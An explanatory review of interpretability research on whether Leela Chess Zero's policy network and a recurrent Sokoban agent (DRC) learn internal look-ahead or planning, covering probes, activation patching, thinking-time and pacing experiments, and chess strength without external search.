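# Learned look-ahead and planning inside chess and Sokoban networks: what the interpretability evidence shows

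## The question, the two games and the two networks

Most strong game-playing programs contain a search procedure, which tries out sequences of moves on an internal copy of the game, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best prospects. Some neural networks play well without one. A neural network is a series of numerical operations arranged in layers. Training adjusts the numbers that govern those operations, called weights or parameters. The intermediate values the network computes for a given input are its activations. A game-playing network without a search procedure takes in a position and outputs a move, and its code contains no explicit step for examining what might happen afterwards.

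Since 2024 researchers have examined the internals of two such networks to find out whether they work out future moves anyway. One belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The other is a much smaller network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The researchers are looking for look-ahead, which means using information about possible future moves along at least one line of play to choose the present move.

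### Two explanations of good play

A good move alone doesn't show how a network chose it. A chess network may sacrifice a knight because it has computed the checkmate that follows, or because it learned in training a strong response to similar positions.

A network of this size could not store an answer for every chess position or Sokoban level, which is one reason to expect it to look ahead. In hard chess positions, moving a single pawn to another square can change the answer. A mechanism that computed the consequences of a move would handle all of these cases, and training would tend to strengthen it wherever it improved the score. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that human players and hand-written chess engines already reason about their future moves.

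The rival explanation is an amortised policy, a learned direct mapping from positions to good moves. It stores the results of earlier search or experience during training and uses them for later decisions instead of searching afresh. Such a policy can be more sophisticated than a lookup table, because thousands of partial rules can combine into something accurate enough for tactics. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to recognise from its geometry alone. They also cite evidence that networks of Leela's general type tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits and to improve their predictions gradually, much as a large collection of heuristics would. Heuristics can also produce apparent foresight. A feature such as "a rook can reach the open file beside the king" will correlate with a rook move two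 turns later, though nothing in the network represents that move as a future event.

For Leela, the second explanation comes close to restating the training objective. In normal use the network works inside Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an external program that builds a tree of possible continuations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out the procedure. Each round starts at the current position and, at every position s on the way down the tree, follows the move a with the highest value of

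Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the average result so far of the lines that begin with the move, P is the probability the network gives it, N counts its visits, the sum runs over all legal moves b, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The formula sends visits to moves that have turned out well and, while visits are few, to moves to which the network gives high probability. When a round reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated, the network evaluates it once, and the search passes the estimate back up the path, reversing its sign at every move because one player's gain is the other's loss. After many rounds, each move a at the root has a share π(a) of the visits. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities p(a) to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ π(a) log p(a), which is lowest when every move's probability equals its share.

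The network's policy thus learned to imitate the results of search. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents the architecture of Leela's recent networks, describes a loop in which search turns a network into a stronger player and training distils that player's choices back into the network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) states that a released Leela network, newer than the one studied for look-ahead, "only imitates the recorded search statistics". This describes what the network learns to output, but not how it computes that output. The target is a tally at the root of the search, and the training data for that position never includes the lines of play that the search explored to reach it. A network could match the tally through pattern recognition, or through a short look-ahead of its own where patterns are misleading, and the loss function would score both the same.

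The DRC had no search to imitate. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained theirs by model-free reinforcement learning. The network played levels, and training raised the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. "Model-free" means that the designers supplied no component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action (a world model). If the DRC contains a planner, or any part of a model for a planner to use, training produced it. The amortised explanation remains possible, but the network would have learned from about two billion steps of its own play instead of the records of a search program. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write that either the agent has learned to plan or its planning-like behaviour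 comes from complex heuristics.

### Sokoban and chess puzzles

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and must push every box onto a goal square. Moving into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case neither the box nor the player moves. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable many steps before the mistake becomes apparent, so researchers often use the game as a benchmark for planning. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

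The levels come from Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated puzzles with four boxes and four goals each. The grid is 10 × 10 squares, but the border is always wall, so the playable area is 8 × 8. Guez and colleagues divided the collection into unfiltered, medium and hard sets, using successively better-trained DRCs to filter for levels the networks failed to solve. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC on 900,000 unfiltered levels. It lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for each box placed on a goal, lost 1 for each box removed from one, and gained 10 for finishing the level. The reward for placing a box can conflict with the reward for finishing, because the network earns the first immediately, even when the push makes the rest of the level impossible.

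The chess experiments use tactical puzzles from the free chess site Lichess. A "move" here means one turn by one player (a half-move, or ply), so the player makes the 1st and 3rd moves and the opponent makes the 2nd. Every puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In one example from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Without the 3rd move, the 1st would just lose a knight. A move's target square is the square where the piece lands. In this example, it is g6 for the first two moves and h4 for the third.

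Most puzzles can be solved by simple pattern recognition, so Jenner and colleagues filtered a set of 900,000. They discarded puzzles in which a weak network of 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's correct moves. They also discarded those in which Leela gave less than 50% to one of those moves, because a network that misses the solution would not be expected to represent it. The weak network also had to rate the opponent's reply as likely, because otherwise the third move would depend on which reply the opponent chose. About 22,500 puzzles remained. These are hard, forcing positions that Leela solves, and the researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

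The games also differ in what a plan must contain. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan can list only the player's own actions. In chess, a planned line is of little use unless it includes the opponent's best reply.

### The two networks

The chess network is called T82-768x15x24h, after its 768 numbers per square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads per layer. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same model. T82 is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but its tokens, the units it processes, are the 64 squares of the board rather than word fragments. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, and each layer updates all 64 lists in two stages. First, the attention heads move information between squares, with each head computing how much every square should draw on every other. Then a feed-forward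 stage processes each square separately.

The input records where each piece stands and, for every square, which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network does not have to learn the geometry of chess moves from scratch. The part that chooses moves (the policy network) scores each pair of source and target squares using only the final numbers on those two squares. It then rules out illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. If the network represents a future move, the squares involved in that move are therefore the natural place for researchers to look for it.

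A position goes through the 15 layers once, without looping, and the network keeps none of its computation from one turn to the next, so any look-ahead must happen within a single pass. The original model also receives the seven preceding positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned their copy to work without this history because they wanted to alter positions freely, and inventing a matching history for each would have been difficult. Sandmann and colleagues kept the history for most of their experiments.

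The DRC is about eighty times smaller, at 1.29 million parameters, and its design differs in nearly every respect. Its core is three ConvLSTM layers. "Conv" stands for convolution. Each layer applies the same 3 × 3 grid of weights at every square of the board, so it computes each new value from a square and its immediate neighbours. An LSTM (long short-term memory) unit keeps a memory and learns gates that control what enters and leaves it. Combining the two gives a memory in the shape of the board. Each layer holds 32 maps, or channels, each with one number per square.

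One pass through the layers is a tick. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs three ticks before every action, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom layer at the next tick. This gives nine layers of serial computation per step (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). A 3 × 3 convolution carries information only one square at a time, so to move it faster the designers also feed each map's average and maximum into the next round of computation. A final block converts the maps into a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come.

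Unlike T82, the DRC carries its memory from one game step to the next. The median solution in its training set takes 30 steps, and over a level of that length the computation can run through 270 layers in sequence. The agent could therefore form a plan gradually while it is already moving. The memory also allows an experiment that T82's design rules out. Researchers can give the DRC extra "thinking steps" and check whether it then plays better. During these steps, it sees the same position again and the researchers discard its actions.

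Researchers have studied two separately trained copies of DRC(3,3). Both papers led by Mohammad Taufeeque, from the Berkeley research organisation FAR.AI, analyse a network trained for two billion steps on small colour images of the board. Bush and colleagues trained their own for 250 million steps. Their network receives an 8 × 8 board in symbolic form, with each square marked as one of seven types. It can stand still, and it loses only 0.01 points per step. Where the two lines of work agree, the finding does not depend on the accidents of one training run. The two lines of work are not wholly independent, though, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers.

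### Look-ahead, plans, planning and search

Some claims that a network "plans" are stronger than others. The chess work makes the most modest one. Jenner and colleagues test whether Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, and they state that they did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish between a plan, the causal representation of a plan, and search. A plan is a sequence of future actions, meaning all the actions a_t for times t later than the present. A network causally represents a plan if two conditions hold for some simple model m, such as a logistic regression. First, given the network's present internal state z_t and a hypothetical later state of the game s_k, m must predict the action that the agent would take there, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average. Second, when an experimenter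 edits z_t so that m predicts a different plan, the agent's actions must follow the edited plan. Search has stricter requirements. It is a decision process that generates several explicit, competing plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial, and the evaluation may rely on rough heuristics.

Bush and colleagues' standard falls in between. In reinforcement learning, planning usually means consulting an explicit world model, so a model-free agent would fail that test by definition. They therefore require that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. How the agent predicts consequences does not matter. They argue that this stays close to usage in classical AI, where planning is a search for actions that reach a goal, and in neuroscience, where it means selecting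 actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The second condition matters most, but their test for it is comparatively lenient, because they accept signs that the agent avoids bad plans or improves them as evidence of evaluation.

The path-channels paper approaches the matter through parts. In an appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that any search algorithm needs:

- a representation of states;
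- a transition model, which determines the states that each action can lead to;
- a heuristic, which decides what to explore next;
- a value function, which decides between plans once exploration ends.

Leela's MCTS uses the formula given earlier as its heuristic and takes its values from the results passed back up the tree. A*, a classical method for finding shortest paths, explores first the state with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining, and makes its final choice by actual path length. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, orders and prunes moves by rules and applies a learned evaluation to the positions at the ends of its lines. The list states what search requires, but a network with something resembling each part does not necessarily compare complete alternatives.

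An imaginary Sokoban program can meet some of these standards and fail others. The program stores one complete route for every level it has met, and follows that route. Its actions can all be predicted from its memory, and overwriting the route makes it follow the new one, so it fully meets the 2024 definition of causally representing a plan. Yet it fails the second condition of Bush and colleagues because it evaluates nothing, and would push a box into a corner if the edited route led there. It is a pure amortised policy. If the program also had a rule to erase the last few squares of a route that runs into a wall and draw a different continuation, it could fairly be said to form, evaluate and follow plans. It still would not search, because it would never compare two routes and pick the better one. Evidence that a network has a plan therefore does not by itself count against amortisation,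 and evidence that it repairs its plan does not establish search.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small model trained to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations. The researcher records the activations in many positions, labels each position with that information, such as the direction in which a box will later leave a given square, and trains the probe to predict the label. Most probes are linear, so they only compute weighted sums and have little capacity to compute the answer independently. The simplest ones in Bush and colleagues have 160 parameters and read 32 numbers from a single square. As a further check, researchers apply the same kind of probe to the raw board or to a network with random weights, where it should do much worse. But a probe that passes every check still shows only that the information is present. Taufeeque and colleagues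 stress that the network may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and observe how the network's behaviour changes, if at all.

Activation patching is one way to do so. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" copy that differs in some small respect, such as a missing pawn. The researcher then runs the clean position again, but replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted run and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there. If the output shifts sharply, the replaced activation held information that the network needed and that the small change had altered. Jenner and colleagues measure the shift in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the correct move; a fall of 1 takes a move from 50% to about 27%. They select corruptions that disrupt Leela's choice of move but barely affect a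 much weaker network, so that the method picks out what Leela computes beyond the obvious. Patching shows where the information is held and that the output depends on it, but not what the information is.

In ablation, a blunter method, the researcher sets a component to zero or to its average value and sees what the network can no longer do. A large drop in performance shows that the network needed the component, though not necessarily for the suspected purpose, because an unnatural value can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the component's function. Good ablation studies therefore ablate other components of similar size for comparison, or narrow the intervention. In the path-channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues set only a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from its current input. This removes what the channel had carried over from earlier steps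 but leaves its short-term computation intact.

### What each explanation predicts

These methods can distinguish look-ahead from amortisation only if the two explanations predict different results. Their predictions differ on the four points below, but these are tendencies rather than strict implications. For example, a recurrent network built from heuristics may also need several ticks before its output settles, and a network that does look ahead may break down on boards far larger than any it trained on.

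| Test | Look-ahead or planning predicts | An amortised policy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Better play, above all on problems with long solutions | Little gain once the output has settled |
| Unfamiliar positions | Success wherever the same rules apply, because the network computes the answer afresh | Failure that grows with distance from the training data |
| Interventions on future moves | Editing the activations that stand for a later move changes the present move in the way the edit implies | No specific effect, or only general damage |
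| Comparison of alternatives | Under search, several candidate lines, a value for each and a selection among them; under single-line look-ahead, one line only | Direct scores for the present moves, with no lines of play behind them |

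## Behaviour that looks like planning

Researchers can test two of the predictions above, better play with extra computation and success in unfamiliar positions, by observing only a network's behaviour. They ran these tests on the DRC years before anyone examined its activations, and the results gave them a reason to do so.

### Three behavioural tests

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) judged planning entirely by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning that requires an explicit model should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. By their three tests, an agent that plans should handle new situations when there are too many to memorise, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time.

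After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen, unfiltered Sokoban levels. Networks with built-in planning structure did worse. I2A, which simulates possible futures, solved 84%, and a value iteration network, which copies a classical planning algorithm, solved 56%. But a ResNet, a standard feed-forward network with no memory between steps, solved 96%, so success on new levels of ordinary difficulty is weak evidence of how a network finds its solutions.

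For the second test, Guez and colleagues limited the number of training levels and compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs one tick per step. With 10,000 levels, the larger network's solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. If the networks were memorising levels, the larger one should have had the wider gap, because it has more room to store answers. Both networks had trained on levels with four boxes. With seven boxes on the same grid, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1).

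Five trained DRCs, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, improved by about 5% when made to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve, so memory alone does not produce the effect.

### What thinking time changes

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own DRC(3,3), which solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels without extra thinking steps. Adding six thinking steps, or 18 ticks, raised the success rate on these levels by 4.7%, but it fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The network already solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, so extra time can add almost nothing there.

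The medium set also favours the effect. Guez and colleagues filtered it with a small DRC whose memory they erased at every step, so it contains levels that a policy without memory tends to get wrong. Computation carried over from earlier steps should help most on these levels.

Within the medium set, levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average, but the number of steps needed did not track the number of positions an A* search must examine. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, it pushed its first box onto a goal about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a shorter account by the same team, adds that on these levels thinking time greatly delays the first three boxes but barely changes when the fourth arrives. The team describes the network as greedy by default, which fits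 the immediate reward for every box on a goal. In one level, the network without thinking steps first moves one box aside and then blocks the path of a third box while pushing a second towards its goal. After six thinking steps, it starts with the second box, which leaves room for the others.

More thinking time can also make performance worse. In one medium level, thinking led the agent to take a longer route. In a level from another collection, the network succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more. One possible explanation is that the network keeps rewriting a single plan, since a search that keeps the best plan found so far would not normally lose a solution this way. Alternatively, the activations may drift because the network never saw the same position so many times in a row during training.

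The benefit appeared early, mostly within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. In Bush and colleagues' copy of the DRC, it emerged together with plans that probes could decode. As Taufeeque and colleagues continued training, the benefit grew a little on hard levels and then stopped growing, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. They suspect that the network had become better at taking extra time on its own when it needed to.

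### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes walks in a cycle, returning to its starting square without touching a box. This changes nothing on the board, and the agent is still penalised for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium validation levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five steps.

They argue that pacing gives the network more time to compute. Their DRC has no action for standing still, so it can only wait by walking. A few extra steps incur only a small penalty compared with the reward for finishing a level, or with the penalties that accumulate until the time limit if a bad push makes the level unsolvable.

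Part of the evidence comes from probes that predict where the boxes will go. The researchers scored these decoded plans by F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that penalises both false predictions and missed ones. On hard levels, plans scored 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same time step in episodes where the agent was not pacing. Plans then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them, and lengthened by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37. The comparison matches steps by time but not by plan quality, so some of the difference may arise because poor plans have more room to improve.

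Interventions give stronger evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles that otherwise occurred in the first five steps. The researchers also stopped the agent just before a cycle and replaced the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps, the length of a median training solution, on the path it would have taken after the cycle. The cycles therefore seem to help the agent mainly by giving it more time to compute.

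In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could choose to do nothing. The agent lost 0.1 points for each move and 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for each pause, depending on the network. They describe this as a bonus for inaction, although pausing always lost points. The smaller the penalty for pausing, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps spent in cycles, pauses included, stayed roughly constant. This suggests that most cycles are not navigation errors, because a smaller penalty for pausing would not correct such errors. The experiment does not show what the agent gains by waiting, since an agent that idled for no reason would also switch from moving in cycles to pausing if pausing lost fewer points.

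The researchers call the cycles deliberate, but they found little sign that the network represents that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect pacing reached an F1 of only 31%, against 12.8% for always guessing "yes". The agent may simply wander while its unfinished plan favours no push strongly enough.

### Larger levels

The DRC's final block accepts maps of only one size, which limits the full network to 10 × 10 grids. The recurrent core is convolutional and can run on a board of any size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final block and left the core's weights unchanged.

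At the last tick, every square of the top layer carries information about the agent's next action. The researchers read this information with probes and combined the readings across the board using their average, their maximum and the share that were positive. They fitted the combination's few weights on 3,000 levels to imitate the original final block. On medium validation levels, the combination gave the same action as that block 77.9% of the time.

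Even with this rough substitute, the network solved levels well outside its training range. The researchers tested it on a public collection of Sokoban puzzles and allowed it 1,000 steps per level.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 × 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The low solve rates are hard to interpret, because the puzzles differ from Boxoban levels in more than size, and the network failed more than half of even those that fit within 10 × 10. In most sets, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat and further steps did not help, though one large level needed 128. On a series of long but simple zig-zag levels, the network solved every size up to 15 × 15 and none beyond,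 regardless of thinking time.

### What repeated local corrections would predict

A fixed table of positions and actions cannot produce these results, because it would return the same action every time it received the same position and would have no entries for larger boards. A recurrent network that uses only heuristics is harder to rule out.

Suppose the DRC had only learned to apply local rules at every tick, such as "continue a box's route in the direction it is heading" and "erase the end of a route that meets a wall". Its routes would still grow longer and more accurate with more ticks. The extra ticks would help most on levels with long solutions, and the agent would make fewer premature pushes once its routes were complete. The rules would also work on larger boards. Such a network would not be searching, though it might count as planning under the looser definitions.

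Part of the gain could come from an even simpler process, in which extra ticks give information time to spread across the board. Each convolution passes detailed information only to neighbouring squares, so the network may choose its first action before information about a distant wall has reached the box it affects. This ambiguity led Bush and colleagues to examine the network's activations.

### Chess strength without external search

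Researchers cannot run the thinking-time test on Leela's network, but they can measure how well it plays without examining its internals. They usually use the Elo scale, on which a player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76% of them.

Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess bot that used only Leela's policy network, in a slightly smaller version than they studied. It reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, well below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

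In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion examples. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the legal move it scores highest. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

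The rating depends heavily on the opposition. The same network was rated 2299 against bots on Lichess. *CHSM8* (2026), which tests chess models against Stockfish, rates it at 2505. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings against humans and bots differ because humans resign lost games that bots play on, bots punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. When their player's top five moves all seemed certain to win and Stockfish agreed, it played Stockfish's choice, because on its own it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

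Newer networks are somewhat stronger. *Chessformer* rates a recent Leela network of 191 million parameters at 2374 when it uses its policy alone, on a scale that fixes Ruoss and colleagues' largest model at 2299. The network reaches 2466 when it evaluates the position after every legal move and chooses the best, which amounts to an external search one move deep. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the policy of Leela's BT4 network won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

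External search still adds a great deal of playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues measured its effect on Leela and AlphaZero, CHSM8's evaluation includes a model called ChessLFM, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tests one network with up to 100,000 searches per move. The ratings below are comparable only within a row.

| Network | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
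| Leela (policy; 400 simulations) | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| AlphaZero (policy; 400 simulations) | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | 314 |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (policy; 100,000 searches) | 1658 | 3251 | 1,593 |

The gains from adding a large search show that a single pass does not already do the same work. The network could still perform a short look-ahead internally.

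The network's strength fits either explanation. Ruoss and colleagues see their result as amortised planning, in which training distils an approximation of Stockfish's search into a feed-forward network. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the same network may have learned to look ahead internally, since it resembles Leela in design and strength. In an experiment with smaller models that held the number of parameters constant, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with 16, despite a dip at four, and then stopped rising. This doesn't decide between the explanations, because more layers allow both more steps of internal search and more elaborate patterns.

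Forced-checkmate puzzles give a finer measure because their depth is known. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports how often the policy of a released Leela network finds the whole solution. A mate in five requires five correct moves from the winner and spans nine turns, counting both players.

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

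Some of this decline occurs because longer mates give the network more moves to get right. Dividing each rate by the rate for mates one move shorter gives a rough estimate of how often the network gets the first move right, if the position after that move is about as hard as a typical shorter mate. The estimate still falls, from 99% for a mate in two to 75% for a mate in five. Look-ahead of limited depth would produce this decline, but so would pattern recognition if long mates are rarer and more varied in the training data.

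Tactical skill also doesn't translate directly into playing strength. Further training on puzzles alone raised the same network's accuracy on a broad set of puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, but lowered its playing strength by 258 points.

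## Reading future moves from activations

Probes directly test whether these networks represent later moves internally, which good play and improvement with more computation don't establish. In chess, probes predict where the player will move a piece two turns ahead. In Sokoban, they predict, square by square, where the boxes and the agent will go.

### The third move in chess

Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the same form as one of Leela's attention heads but trained it from scratch. The head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), often moves information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st. It calculates how strongly to link two squares by passing each square's activations through a learned matrix and comparing the results.

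Let t₁ and t₃ be the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and let h(y) be the 768 numbers on square y after a given layer. The probe estimates the probability that the 3rd move lands on y:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ]

U and V are learned matrices with 32 rows and 768 columns, and c is a learned bias. V compresses the activations on the first move's target square to 32 numbers, and U does the same for square y. The dot product of these two lists gives square y's score, and the softmax turns the 64 squares' scores into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations when the other square's are held fixed.

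A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices U′ and V′ and bias c′, finds the square s₃ that the piece leaves:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h(t₃) + c′ ]

This probe receives the true target square t₃ during training but the other probe's prediction of it during testing. When that prediction is wrong, the predicted source square is usually wrong too.

In the puzzle described earlier, White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then checkmates with a rook on h4. The researchers take g6 from Leela's own output for the current move. The target probe compares all 64 squares with g6 and succeeds if h4 scores highest. The source probe compares all squares with h4 and should pick d4, where the rook stands.

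Jenner and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of their puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same probes reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Random guessing would succeed about 1.6% of the time, so even an untrained network passes on some useful information about the pieces. The researchers report no separate accuracy for the source square.

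The choice of puzzles makes 92% accuracy possible. Jenner and colleagues kept only forcing puzzles that Leela solves, so the 3rd move hardly depends on the opponent's choice, and the correct answers are the moves Leela itself would choose in those positions. The result measures how well a probe can read the continuation when there is only one and Leela can find it. It does not mean that Leela represents its next move in 92% of ordinary positions, where often no single next move is settled.

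The filtering also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues found weaker results across their experiments when the two squares differed.

### Longer lines and the opponent's replies

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same copy of Leela and extended the probes to the 5th and 7th moves. Cruz sorted puzzles by their pattern of target squares, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. In a 1123456 puzzle, the opponent's first reply lands on the square the player just moved to, and every later move lands on a new square.

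For these puzzles, moves further ahead were harder to decode. Accuracy rose through the layers and then dropped sharply at the last one. The 7th move was only slightly easier to decode from Leela than from a random network, and Cruz concludes that it is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

The weak result for the 7th move has other possible causes, though. Cruz had only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, compared with 22,000 in the main set, and then divided them by pattern. To get that many, Cruz dropped the requirement that the weak network rate the opponent's reply as likely, and checked Leela's probabilities only for the first three moves. In some of these puzzles, Leela might be unable to find the 7th move even from the position just before it, or the line may not be forced that far.

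Cruz also looked for the opponent's moves. In 12345 puzzles, where all five moves land on different squares, probes decoded the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. The opponent's 4th move was harder to decode than the player's own 5th. Yet patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect on Leela's choice in any group of puzzles where those squares differed from the player's.

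Leela may not use this information, or may use it in a roundabout way that patching one square doesn't disturb, as Cruz suggests. Jenner and colleagues, who saw the same lack of effect for the 2nd move, suggest that removing the opponent's best reply from the calculation does not make the player's 1st move look any worse, so the network would still choose it. The probe's accuracy would be the same under each of these explanations.

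### Labelling a Sokoban board

The chess labels come from the puzzle's principal variation, while the Sokoban labels come from the agent's own behaviour, whether or not it solves the level. Researchers let the agent play to the end, then label every square at each step according to what happened there afterwards.

Bush and colleagues use two concepts for each square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and "box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

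A board of nine squares, surrounded by walls, shows how this works:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | floor | floor | floor |
| **Middle** | agent | box | floor |
| **Bottom** | floor | floor | goal |

Suppose that the agent moves right, up, right and down. The first action pushes the box from the centre to the right-hand edge. The next two take the agent around to the top right corner, directly above the box, and the last pushes the box down onto the goal. At the start, before any of this happens, the labels are:

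| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | agent: never; box: never | agent: from below; box: never | agent: from the left; box: never |
| **Middle** | agent: never; box: never | agent: from the left; box: right | agent: from above; box: down |
| **Bottom** | agent: never; box: never | agent: never; box: never | agent: never; box: never |

The goal's box label is "never" because the box arrives there and stays. After the first action, both of the centre square's labels change to "never", since neither the agent nor the box will use that square again. The other labels stay the same.

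The labels depend on the agent as well as the board. A different agent could solve this level by pushing the box down and then right, which takes six actions instead of four. The centre square's box label would then be "down", and the box label of the square below it would be "right". To predict the labels, a probe has to capture which route this agent will take.

Taufeeque and colleagues label boxes the same way, but for the agent they record the direction in which it next leaves a square. In the example, the agent's starting square would be labeled "right" instead of "never". This suits their definition of a plan, because the label on the agent's current square gives its next action.

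### How much the Sokoban probes recover

Bush and colleagues' 160-parameter probe reads one layer's activations at a single square. A larger probe reads a 3 × 3 patch and has 1,440 parameters. The researchers trained both on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. For comparison, they trained probes of each size on the raw board.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore use macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five labels with equal weight. The table shows these averages as percentages, calculated from the scores the researchers report for each label.

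| Concept and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, one square | 80 | 86 | 85 | 23 |
| Agent, 3 × 3 squares | 88 | 89 | 90 | 46 |
| Box, one square | 87 | 93 | 87 | 25 |
| Box, 3 × 3 squares | 94 | 95 | 94 | 52 |

The network stores most of this information on the square it concerns. Giving the probes the eight surrounding squares as well raises their scores by about eight points at most, but raises the scores of the raw-board probes by 24 to 27. The network also encodes the directions, since scores improved only slightly when Bush and colleagues had the probes predict whether the agent would enter a square or push a box off it, but not in which direction.

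Taufeeque and colleagues tested probes on their own DRC using hard levels, and left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. Their probes, which read 192 numbers per square across all three layers, reached an F1 of 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues because the levels, agent labels and averaging methods differ. In both networks, however, the boxes' routes were easier to decode than the agent's. Bush and colleagues found that mistakes in the decoded agent routes were usually in how the agent walks between pushes. They suspect that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and then fills in the agent's movements.

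The box probe also correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. This figure counts only moves the agent went on to make, so unlike F1, it does not penalise the probe for predicting moves that never happened.

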